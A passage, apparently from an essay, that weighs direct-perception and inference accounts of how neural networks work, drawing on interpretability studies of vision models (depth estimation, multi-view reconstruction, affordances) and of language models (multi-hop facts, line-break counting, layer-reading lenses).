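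Cammarata calls most of the remaining mixtures recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect related things as it develops. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing.

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that comparing this figure with 90% is misleading. The 1.7% came from an older model, GPT-2 XL, with weaker tools. Hindustan Times reports a new estimate of about 70% for GPT-2 XL, from a random sample of 500 neurons. Since the model is the same, the rise must come from better tools, a different standard, or both.

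Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also worries that researchers who understand part of what a neuron does will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron whose role changes when another neuron is active at the same time.

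Nanda's first objection is the trivialisation problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised against Gibson. If any resemblance among the things that activate a neuron is enough to say it has one job, that claim rules out very little. "Do it yourself" and "iy" are connected through the history of training, but someone who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would not predict that it also activates on "do it yourself".

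Prediction is therefore the right test of the descriptions, and Goodfire's companion study used it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to a second model acting as judge. The judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than a near miss. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron. Text written using the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words). These results count against the idea that the descriptions are empty, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

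They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A complete account of a single prediction therefore involves more units in a larger model, even if each one is clean.

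The choice of texts may also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results would hold for gibberish, for attempts to trick a model, or for a randomly generated hidden-state process that the model has to learn from the prompt. The hidden-state process would bear directly on inference, because the right answer depends on a belief state that no familiar word or phrase reveals.

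Two other studies of language models support parts of Cammarata's case without relying on his counts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, and used this to trace causal circuits directly through neurons. Sparse here means that few units matter at a time, though each may have more than one meaning.

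The other is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme that looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the model's running state. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, based on what activates it, does not mention John.

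Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a count of cases, so it cannot be compared directly with Cammarata's count of poles. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that individual neurons steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did, which is evidence that the models use the information these neurons carry.

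### What clean units leave open

Clean tuning shows that a short description predicts a unit's strong responses, but it is little evidence of how the unit's value is computed from other values or what later layers do with it. For example, one collision network could have separate units for distance and speed, while another has a single unit for their ratio, tau. Both could be cleanly tuned, but only the first would have premises to combine. Mixed tuning is equally weak evidence against staged inference, because a network can store distance and speed as their sum and difference and still divide distance by speed in a later step.

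Units that each represent a single feature make inference easier to test. When a variable is spread across many units, researchers must first train a map to find it, and Sutter and colleagues showed that the map itself may perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. If one unit represents wheels, researchers can change that unit without a map, although other units may carry the same information. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

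Connections between clean units can also be misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, researchers trained a one-layer transformer, separated its neurons' activity into cleaner features, and calculated the direct weight between each pair of components. The largest weight from the token "IN" to the output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight exists because many connections share the same small space, and other pathways usually outweigh its effect. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect barely changed the model's loss.

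Olah and colleagues read the car circuit largely from its weights, so the same caution applies to it. A direct test would raise the wheel unit's activation without changing the photograph and measure how much the car unit's activation increases, first with windows above the wheel and then without them. In the simplified circuit, a visible body and windows give an activation of 0.5, and the wheel signal raises it by 1. With the body alone, the total is −0.5, which the threshold turns into an activation of 0, so the same signal raises the activation only to 0.5. The difference comes entirely from the threshold, so the filter and inference accounts predict it equally well.

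A better sign would be a change in whether the wheel counts as evidence for a car. For example, if the network represents the object as upside down, a wheel at the top should become evidence for a car. Changing only the represented orientation, while holding the image and the wheel signal fixed, should then reverse the wheel's effect. The simplified car detector could not produce that reversal with its fixed weights. A later unit that did would be combining a part with a separately represented fact about the scene.

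## Depth, layout and possible actions in vision models

A network might also represent the camera's tilt separately and combine it with other evidence. Tilt matters when a network judges distance from a single photograph, because the same image can fit different distances depending on where the camera points.

### Distance from one photograph

A photograph of a road carries at least two cues to the distance of a car ahead. One is the car's size in the image. If the car is H metres tall and its image is h pixels tall, its distance is

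Z = f × H/h

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The other cue is the place in the image where the car touches the road. If the road is flat, the camera is Y metres above it, and the car's base appears y pixels below the horizon, the distance is

Z = f × Y/y

Suppose f is 700 pixels, the camera is 1.6 m above the road, and a car 1.4 m tall is 14 m away. Its image is 70 pixels tall and its base is 80 pixels below the horizon, so both formulas give 14 m.

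In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested which of the two cues, size or position, a network uses. The network was MonoDepth, which had been trained on images from cameras on a car. They cut cars out of some images and pasted them into others, at sizes and positions matching distances up to three times the original. When size and position changed together, the network's estimates were about right. When only the position changed, the estimates still rose with distance, but they were slightly too high and varied more. When only the size changed, the estimates stayed the same. If the car in the example shrank to 35 pixels while its base stayed at 80, the size formula would give 28 m, but MonoDepth would still estimate about 14 m.

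This result fits a Gibsonian account. The ratio f/y gives the distance in camera heights, here 8.75, whatever the object is. The ratio h/y is a better example of an invariant, because h and y shrink in proportion as a car drives away and the ratio stays at 0.875, the car's height as a fraction of the camera's (1.4/1.6). On flat ground, the image therefore specifies both distance and size in camera heights, and a network whose camera is always at the same height can convert them to metres with fixed weights.

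A follower of Helmholtz would reply that the ground formula also needs premises, namely that the ground is flat and that the system knows the camera's height and tilt. Suppose the camera tilts upwards, moving the whole scene 20 pixels down the image, so that the car's base is now 100 pixels below the centre. A network that assumed a level camera would answer 700 × 1.6/100 = 11.2 m, while one that measured the tilt correctly would subtract the 20 pixels and answer 14 m.

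MonoDepth corrected for only part of the camera's tilt. Van Dijk and de Croon calculated where the horizon would be in the network's depth map by extending the road surface to infinite distance. In ordinary images, this horizon moved only 0.60 pixels for each pixel the true horizon moved. When they cropped the images at different heights to imitate larger tilts, it moved 0.71 pixels. If the network corrected for 0.7 of the tilt in the example, it would subtract 14 pixels and estimate 13.0 m.

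A perceiver that combined a prior for a level camera with noisy evidence of tilt would make this kind of partial correction, but so would a network that averaged two direct responses, one to the base's position in the frame and one to its position relative to the horizon. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the network's estimate would be 0.3 × 11.2 + 0.7 × 14 = 13.2 m. Van Dijk and de Croon treated the network as a black box, so their results fit both accounts. To distinguish them, researchers could look for an internal state that represents the tilt and change it. If the network represents the pose and uses it to infer depth, its depth estimates for the road and every obstacle on it should shift together.

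There is better evidence that the network does not first identify the object. It often showed flat road where a fridge or a dog had been pasted in, but it detected them once they had a dark shadow underneath. Even then, it detected the fridge only up to the edge between its two doors. The network also detected black triangles, and it detected a car almost completely when only the bottom and side edges were left. It therefore responds directly to a strong edge where something meets the ground and fills in the region above. These results come from one network with one training set, in which nearly every car had a shadow beneath it.

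### Features for objects, outlines and depth

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small patches. It learned from a huge, varied collection of unlabeled images, and developers use its activations for many tasks. To find out which features these tasks use, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder that describes each patch using at most 8 of 32,000 features. For linear probes on three tasks, they then scored each feature by multiplying its average activation by how strongly the probe's weights pointed in the feature's direction.

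The probes for the three tasks used mostly different features. Naming the object used a wide range of them, though this may be partly because there are so many classes. Segmentation, which divides the image into regions, depended on features for outlines, and its 50 most important features were all active along the edges of objects.

To study depth, Fel and colleagues removed particular cues from images and recorded which features changed. The depth features fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective cues such as converging lines, to shadows and gradual changes of light, and to changes from fine to coarse texture. Some features responded to a mixture of these.

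The depth probe only adds up these cues, much as a single unit can combine sight and touch. It therefore uses them directly, without an intermediate judgement about scene layout. DINOv2 has no depth output, so the experiment shows which cues a later system can pick up but not whether DINOv2 uses them for anything related to depth.

Fel and colleagues call some of the features for naming objects "Elsewhere" features. In a photograph of a rabbit, one of these is active on patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself, and it stops being active when the researchers remove the rabbit. A patch of grass contains no information about rabbits, so attention must have brought that information from other patches. The feature seems to represent both that the image contains a rabbit and that the patch is not part of it.

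That is a promising sign of an inference stage that nobody designed. But the network must already have detected the rabbit to produce the feature, so a probe that uses the feature as evidence for "rabbit" may only be recovering a conclusion the network had already reached. Researchers would also need to change the state that carries each fact and check that the feature responds as expected.

### Reconstructing a scene from several views

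Recovering a scene from several photographs is a harder problem. The standard software for it closely resembles Helmholtz's theory of perception as inference, because each stage uses the results of the previous one as premises. It finds distinctive points in each image, matches them across images, calculates the camera positions from the matches, and then locates the points in space.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VGGT*, replaced these stages with one transformer of about 1.2 billion parameters. It receives anything from one image to hundreds and, in a single forward pass, estimates each camera's position and direction, the depth of every pixel, and the three-dimensional position of every pixel (the point map). It also produces features for tracking points from one image to another. The only structure that Wang and colleagues built in for the task is that attention within each image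 alternates with attention across all the images. They trained the network with the loss

L = L(camera) + L(depth) + L(point map) + 0.05 × L(tracking)

These outputs overlap, since a pixel's depth and the camera's position are enough to calculate its point in space. Training on all of them together still improved accuracy. Using the network's depth and camera estimates to calculate the points in a second step gave better results than using its own point map, although that step was an exact formula outside the network.

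VGGT might still match points and work out the camera geometry internally. The geometry involved can be explained with two cameras side by side, facing the same way. A point that appears 40 pixels above the centre of the left image must appear 40 pixels above the centre of the right image, while its horizontal shift depends on its depth. For cameras in other positions, the possible places for the matching point form a slanted line. This relationship is called epipolar geometry, and a table of nine numbers, the fundamental matrix F, describes it. If x₁ and x₂ are matching points, each written as (horizontal position, height, 1), then

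x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

For the cameras side by side, this equation just says that the two heights are equal. Software can calculate F from eight matches.

In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover F from each layer of VGGT and two similar models, DUSt3R and Depth Anything 3. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the probes' error fell abruptly around layers 12 to 14. From about layer 10, some attention heads in VGGT connected each patch to the patch showing the same point in the other image. In DUSt3R, both the matching and the geometry appeared early in the decoder, the part that combines the two images.

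The probes alone are weak evidence, because VGGT has to output the cameras' positions, and F follows from those by a formula. Interventions are stronger evidence. Bratulić and colleagues switched off the matching heads and recalculated F from the model's predicted cameras. The error grew so much that they regarded it as a complete failure, whereas switching off heads in random early or late layers made little difference. In VGGT, switching off four heads in one layer was enough to cause substantial damage.

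Matching thus appears to be an intermediate stage that the architecture did not impose. In VGGT, the tracking loss rewarded it, but DUSt3R learned to match without a separate tracking target. Bratulić and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may also do other things. Switching them off shows that the network depends on them, but does not show that it computes the cameras from the matches. A better test would redirect the heads to patches 10 pixels higher in the second image. If the network computes the cameras from the matches, its predicted second camera should tilt downwards by about 10/700 radians (0.8 degrees) for a focal length of 700 pixels.

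VGGT can also match patches that are hidden. When Bratulić and colleagues covered patches in one image, about half of the heads that had matched those patches still pointed to the right place. VGGT's geometry became only slightly worse, while methods that calculate F from explicit matches became much worse. The network seems to fill in what is hidden from its surroundings, as an inferential theory would predict. But VGGT first processes each image with a part taken from a DINO model, and Bratulić and colleagues suggest that the ability may come from that model's training, which included recovering masked parts of images. In that case, the ability could be a learned response to the surrounding pattern. VGGT coped with rings of identical objects when uneven lighting provided a clue, but failed, like every other method, when the objects and lighting were completely symmetrical.

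Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding multi-view transformers*, trained probes to read a point map from each layer of a version of DUSt3R. Each probe received only one patch at a time, so it could not work out the relation between the views by itself. The geometry of the first image was already good before the network compared the images. The points of the second image then moved into place over several layers. The rotation between the views was right after one block of layers for two overlapping views of a hydrant, but took several blocks for views of similar chairs from nearly opposite sides.

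The matches also improved, from 40% correct at the start to over 60% after six blocks. At first the network matched parts that looked alike, such as one chair leg with another, and later it matched parts that were the same point in space. Standard software usually fixes its matches before reconstructing the scene, but this network keeps changing them as it reconstructs. Better geometry may help it find better matches, which in turn improve the geometry, although the probes show only that the two improve together.

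Stary and colleagues also looked for a stage that textbook methods would suggest, in which the network calculates a single position for the second camera and applies it to every point. They found four attention heads that could have distributed this position and cut them off from the patches that might have stored it. The network's reconstructions did not change. This rules against only one possible location, and the position could be stored elsewhere. Still, the network may align the points through local adjustments, without representing the camera position at all.

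### Recognising the same shape

Networks trained on several views also judge shapes about as well as people do. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, used a task in which two of three images show the same object from different angles, and the goal is to pick the image that shows a different object. Some of the objects were chairs and cars, and others were abstract shapes without names.

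VGGT had never trained on this task, so Bonnen and colleagues inferred its answers from its confidence in its depth estimates. They showed it the images in pairs, assuming that it would be least confident about pairs that did not show the same object. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 100%, VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that was not significant. DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's first stage of processing, scored 28.5%. The gap suggests that most of VGGT's performance comes from its later layers, which learned to relate different views. However, the researchers scored DINOv2 by how similar its activations were for different images, so part of the gap could come from the different scoring methods.

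They then found the earliest layer from which the right answer could be read in that layer and all later ones. Trials that VGGT solved in later layers also took people longer, by about 31 milliseconds per layer. In layer 15, attention from a chosen spot on one object went to the same spot on the object in the other view, which fits the matching stage that Bratulić and colleagues found.

Bonnen and colleagues caution that the link between VGGT's layers and people's reaction times may only reflect how difficult each trial is, and not that people and the network go through the same steps. People move their eyes back and forth between the images, whereas VGGT makes a single pass. The link remained after they took the network's confidence into account, but it was much weaker (a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.80 for averages over groups of trials).

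### Judging a relation between relations

Researchers can control the intermediate steps better when the task itself defines them. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) studies vision transformers on two tasks with simple coloured shapes. In the easier one, the network classifies whether two objects have the same shape and colour. In the harder one, the input is two pairs of objects, and the correct output is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "different" if they match in only one.

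Most of the experiments used CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, which the researchers trained further on these tasks. In its first layers, attention stayed mostly within each object. In later layers, it connected the two objects of a pair and then, in the harder task, one pair with the other. Nothing in the architecture required this order, which a person might also follow to solve the problem.

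The early layers stored shape and colour separately. Using linear alignment maps, Lepori and colleagues copied the colour of an object from one image into the network's state for another image without changing the shape. When this made the two objects match, the network's answer changed to "same". This also worked with colours the network had not seen. When they added the internal states for two known colours, the network could usually compare the resulting state correctly, but it failed with random states.

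In the harder task, a linear probe could read whether each pair matched from about layer 5 onwards. The researchers then took a pair that matched and pushed the network's state in the direction for "different". The effect of this change should depend on the other pair:

| First pair after the push | Other pair | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same → different | Same | Same | Different |
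| Same → different | Different | Different | Same |

A push that merely favoured one answer would work in only one of these cases. At layer 5, the network reliably behaved as though the pair's relation had changed. Pushing a pair further towards its existing relation had little effect. This is the clearest inference stage in the vision models discussed here, since the network represents two intermediate judgements and combines them into a new conclusion.

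In deeper layers, the same push failed, although the probe could still decode the judgement almost perfectly. The network had presumably already used the information and kept a copy that no longer affected the answer.

Similar stages appeared in DINOv2, but an earlier model, DINO, did not show them in the harder task, and neither did a network trained from scratch in the easier one. Lepori and colleagues then used two additional losses to encourage the stages. One made networks store shape and colour separately, and the other rewarded attention that moved from objects to pairs and then between pairs. In the easier task, either loss raised the accuracy of a network trained from scratch from 76.5% to about 94%. In the harder one, the network reached 94.1% with both losses but stayed near chance otherwise. Even with both, it scored only 77.4% on new combinations of familiar shapes and colours.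 Training therefore does not always produce staged processing, even when the task cannot easily be solved without it.

### What a scene allows people to do

Gibson thought that people perceive affordances as directly as they perceive surfaces. *In Defense of the Direct Perception of Affordances* (Fouhey, Wang and Gupta, 2015) tested whether computers could do the same with photographs of rooms. Its definition of "direct" drew on Ullman, who gave arithmetic as an example. Adding two single digits by looking up the answer is direct, but adding longer numbers is not, because it divides into single-digit additions. The paper therefore called a system direct if it went from pixels to affordances without calculating anything that people had specified in advance and could interpret, such as object categories.

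They labelled where a person could stand, sit, lie or reach by fitting simplified human bodies into three-dimensional scans of the rooms. They built two direct systems, one a neural network and the other a collection of templates for image patches. The mediated systems first estimated either the category of each region or the direction each surface faced, and a second program derived the affordances from that estimate. The table gives the best average precision for each kind of system, where 100 is perfect.

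| Affordance | Direct | Through estimated categories | Through estimated surface directions | Through true categories or directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 88.6 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 93.1 |
| Sitting upright | 37.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 56.2 |
| Reaching with the feet | 71.7 | 62.1 | 65.8 | 82.5 |
| Reaching with the hands | 56.6 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 69.4 |
| Lying down | 82.1 | 72.7 | 74.4 | 90.4 |

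Direct systems always outperformed mediated systems that had to estimate their intermediate facts. When the mediated systems were given the true facts, they did better than the direct ones, so categories and surfaces are useful for inference when they are correct. Estimating them hurt performance because errors in the first step carried over to the second. For judging where to sit, a set of 40 categories scored higher than a set of 13 when the true categories were supplied (56.2 against 48.0), but lower when the system had to estimate them (25.1 against 28.1).

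Some of the errors come from committing to one answer too early. Suppose a system gives a region a probability of 0.4 of being a bookshelf, 0.3 of being a chair and 0.3 of being a sofa. If it passes on only the most probable category, the next step will conclude that nobody can sit there. If it passes on all three probabilities, the next step can give sitting a probability of 0.6. The experiment is therefore evidence against inference that treats unreliable premises as certain, and much weaker evidence against inference that keeps track of uncertainty. In VGGT, where the estimates of depth and camera position were good and the second step was exact, inference through intermediate facts was more accurate.

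The definition of "direct" also concerns what the designers asked the network to produce. Nobody examined the internal representations of Fouhey and colleagues' network, which could have learned to represent surfaces or chairs as an intermediate step. Their argument that a shallow network can often do the same job does not rule out that possibility.

A system for driving in a video game shows how much depends on where one draws the boundary. Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, distinguished their approach from two others. Mediated perception identifies the lanes, cars and other objects and builds a model of the surroundings. A behaviour reflex goes straight from the image to the steering wheel. In between, their own network estimated 13 numbers, including the car's angle to the road and its distances to lane markings and the cars ahead. They called this direct perception,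 after Gibson. A hand-written program then steered the car according to

steering = C × (angle − distance from the lane's centre/road width)

where C is a constant for the driving conditions. A car 0.4 m off centre on a road 8 m wide, already heading back at an angle of 0.05 radians, needs no steering, because 0.05 − 0.4/8 = 0.

The system drove without collisions, while a behaviour reflex network trained in traffic often hit the cars in front. Chen and colleagues point out that human drivers act differently in the same situation. If half of them pass a slow car on the left and half on the right, a network that minimises squared error will learn the average, which is to drive straight into the car. The comparison was uneven, however, because the reflex network learned from over 80,000 images and the system's network from nearly 485,000.

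Only the first half of this system is direct. The network estimates the distance to a car without first drawing a box round it, but the program then uses that distance and the car's speed to decide whether to slow down or change lanes. The 13 numbers are therefore intermediate variables in the system as a whole, and Chen and colleagues built the inference stage themselves. Their results support choosing intermediate variables that suit the task, which is compatible with either theory of perception.

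*Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior, brains, and deep neural networks*, published in PNAS in 2025, addresses the separate question of whether people's own perception of affordances depends on recognising objects. People marked which of six ways of moving, such as walking, swimming or climbing, each photographed scene allowed. The researchers also took measurements from brain scans and from networks shown the same kind of scenes. They then tested whether scenes that were alike in one set of measurements were also alike in another.

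Activity in scene-responsive brain areas reflected the possible ways of moving through a scene, independently of its objects, surface materials and type, and of the task people performed in the scanner. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the brain infers these affordances only from the objects it recognises. However, the brain may not detect them directly, because it could derive them from something else, such as the shape of the open space. Similarity between activity patterns also does not show that the brain uses those patterns to decide where to go.

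Networks trained on visual tasks such as recognising objects or scenes matched people's judgements of possible actions (affordances) less well than their judgements of objects. Training on affordance labels improved the match, but no network captured people's judgements fully. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that what a system represents depends on its senses, its goals and what it can do, which is one possible explanation. A network that only labels photographs never has to cross a river or climb a slope, so its training does not require it to distinguish the two in the way a walker must.

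## Intermediate steps in language models

A language model receives text as a list of tokens, each with its own number, and learns to predict the next token. Language models do not perceive anything, but they give the clearest cases of a network that represents an intermediate fact and works out an answer from it. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model must either work out that the state is Texas or have learned a direct link from Dallas to the answer, so researchers know which fact to look for. By contrast, nobody knows in advance whether a network that judges depth needs the camera's tilt.

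### From Dallas to Austin through Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a replacement for the model's feedforward layers with 30 million sparse features, which are easier to label than neurons, and traced which features activated which others on this sentence. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group, which raises the scores of capital cities in general. This group and the Texas features together raised the score of "Austin".

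The replacement model only approximates the original, so the researchers tested the result by changing activations inside the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave a word that was not a capital. They then found the features for California by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the sentence. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features on the original sentence, the model answered "Sacramento".

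These results are consistent with a step that combines a represented state with a represented request for its capital. The swap alone is weaker evidence for this step than it looks, because "Sacramento" is also the answer to the Oakland sentence. The swap would give the same result if the features labelled "California" actually represented the answer "Sacramento".

Testing the same swap on several questions can show whether a model's representation holds an intermediate fact or only the final answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers replaced a model's representation of France with that of China in sentences about France's capital, main language and continent, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. A representation that held only "Beijing" could not have supplied the continent. Across sixteen kinds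 of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer became the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the replacement was twice as strong. The swaps worked most reliably for countries. They worked poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model computes with directions other than the ones the researchers changed.

The model therefore uses the country as an intermediate variable and combines it with a separate request, which is a sign that it draws a conclusion from premises. The sentences are unambiguous, so these tests provide no evidence about priors or competition between explanations.

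### Shortcuts beside the steps

Lindsey and colleagues found that the two-step route in the Dallas sentence "coexists alongside" a shortcut. Texts that mention Dallas presumably often mention Austin too, so training can link the two cities directly.

A successful swap does not show which route normally contributes more. Suppose the Texas features add 3 to Austin's score, the shortcut adds 4, and the California features add 3 to Sacramento's score. Removing Texas and adding California leaves Austin ahead by 4 to 3. But the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. If the Texas features contribute −3 instead of 0, Austin's score falls to 1 and Sacramento wins, even though the shortcut normally contributes more than the Texas features. The example was also selected, since Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter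 of the prompts they tried.

How often models use shortcuts depends on the questions. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might link the actress to the United States without finding the year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, removing such shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three in one set of tests. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports a direct dependency between subject and answer when models correctly answered two-step questions from two datasets.

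Testing models on invented facts ensures that they haven't already memorized a direct link between question and answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models trained on invented facts could combine an invented fact with a real one without writing out the steps, but failed to combine two invented facts this way, even though they knew both.

Later models did better on natural facts. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, from January 2026, used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Few texts would state that answer directly. Without writing out any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

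Even when a model represents the intermediate facts, they may not appear in the expected order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the earliest layer at which they could read each fact from two models, on questions the models answered correctly. In two-step questions, the answer never appeared before the intermediate fact. In four-step questions, the answer was readable from Llama 3 8B at the last word of the question from layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate fact became readable at the question's subject only at layer 5.6. The researchers propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once and later layers select among them. On this account, models answer long questions more by combining cues than by reasoning one step at a time.

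### Counting the characters in a line

Judging the length of a line is the nearest thing to perception in text. Many documents limit lines to a fixed width. A person writing on a card can see the edge, but a language model receives only token numbers, which do not include the length of a word or the position of the edge. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually predicted the line breaks correctly at every width.

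In one example, the line width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs ten. Only eight are left, so the line should break. The model represents the character count and the line width, uses them to calculate the number of characters remaining, and compares this number with the length of the likely next word.

Attention heads in the first layer estimate the number of characters since the last line break by allowing about four characters per token, so the estimate after ten tokens is about 40. They also correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer make the estimate more precise.

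Ten features each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, much as place cells in a mouse's brain respond to particular places. The model's average states for the 150 possible counts lie on a curve that twists through six dimensions rather than along a single direction, even though a linear probe can read the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). Changing the model's state within those six dimensions to match a different count was enough to change its prediction of a line break.

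A model that represents numbers along a curve can compare two of them by rotating one to line up with the other. In a simplified version, the character count and the line width are points on the same circle, with 2 degrees for each character. An attention head rotates the count forward by 10 degrees and measures the cosine of the angle between the two. For a width of 50, which is at 100 degrees, the score is 1 at a count of 45, 0.99 at 42 and 0.64 at 20. For a width of 80, the same head responds most at 75, so a single fixed rotation detects the approaching edge for any width. If the model stored both numbers along a line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the edge.

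This head would give the same score with no characters left as with ten, since both are 10 degrees out of alignment. A second head that responds most with ten left would score 0.94 with none left and 1 with ten left, so the two heads together distinguish the cases. Gurnee and colleagues found several such heads in the model, each with a different offset, and showed that changing the model's representation of how many characters remained also changed its line breaks.

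Each head looks like a tuned detector because it responds most at a certain distance from the edge, as boundary cells do when an animal is near a wall. It also calculates the difference between two quantities that the model represents separately. Tuning describes how the model represents the numbers, and calculation describes how it derives a third number from two others. By the earlier definitions, the comparison is an inference stage even though each head is a fixed filter. The first estimate of the count is closer to direct tuning, since it comes straight from the tokens.

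Inferring the line width is a small inverse problem. If a line has 47 characters and the next line starts with a six-letter word, the width must be between 47 and 53, because the word and a space did not fit. If another line has 50 characters and a four-letter word did not fit, the range narrows to 50–53. An ideal observer would combine these limits. This part of the task most resembles Helmholtz's inference from ambiguous evidence, but its mechanism is still unknown. Gurnee and colleagues do not determine whether the model combines the limits or just takes the longest line so far or a running average.

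The researchers also constructed an illusion. In records of code changes, "@@" marks a place where a line's character count may restart. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, attention heads that normally attend to the last line break also attended to the "@@", and the model stopped predicting the next line break. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect. They suggest that the model misapplies a learned prior. But their evidence shows that the heads attend to the wrong place, which is as consistent with a bias in processing as with a represented assumption.

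The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone. This failed because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and width. They learned what to look for from the sparse features. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* extends the work to open models and finds that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks.

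### Reading a model layer by layer

Another way to find intermediate steps is to translate each layer's state into words. A language model multiplies its final state by a table of weights to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this table to the state of an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that this method found strong evidence for the intermediate fact by layer 5 of a model, after which the score of the final answer began to rise.

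The logit lens works badly in early layers because they may use different directions for the same things. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a linear map for each layer to match the model's final output. But a state that represents "spider" in a question about legs usually leads to the output "8", so the trained map can learn to give "8" instead of "spider". The Jacobian lens, which the 2026 Anthropic study introduced, uses a map that nobody trains to predict the answer:

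J = average of ∂(final state)/∂(state at this layer)

scores = W × norm(J × state at this layer)

Here W is the model's output table and norm is its usual rescaling. J records how a small change in the layer's state changes the final state at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand texts. Suppose the first number in the final state raises the score for "spider" and the second raises the score for "web", but a middle layer represents a spider with its second number. The logit lens would decode the middle state (0, 1) as "web". If raising the middle layer's second number by 0.1 usually raises the final state's first number by 0.1, J converts (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the Jacobian lens gives "spider".

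| Lens | What replaces the remaining layers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Nothing | Mostly unreadable in early layers |
| Tuned | A linear map trained to match the final output | Tends to skip ahead to the answer |
| Jacobian | The average effect of small changes on present and later outputs | Finds only concepts with a single-token name, and is noisy in the first third of the layers |

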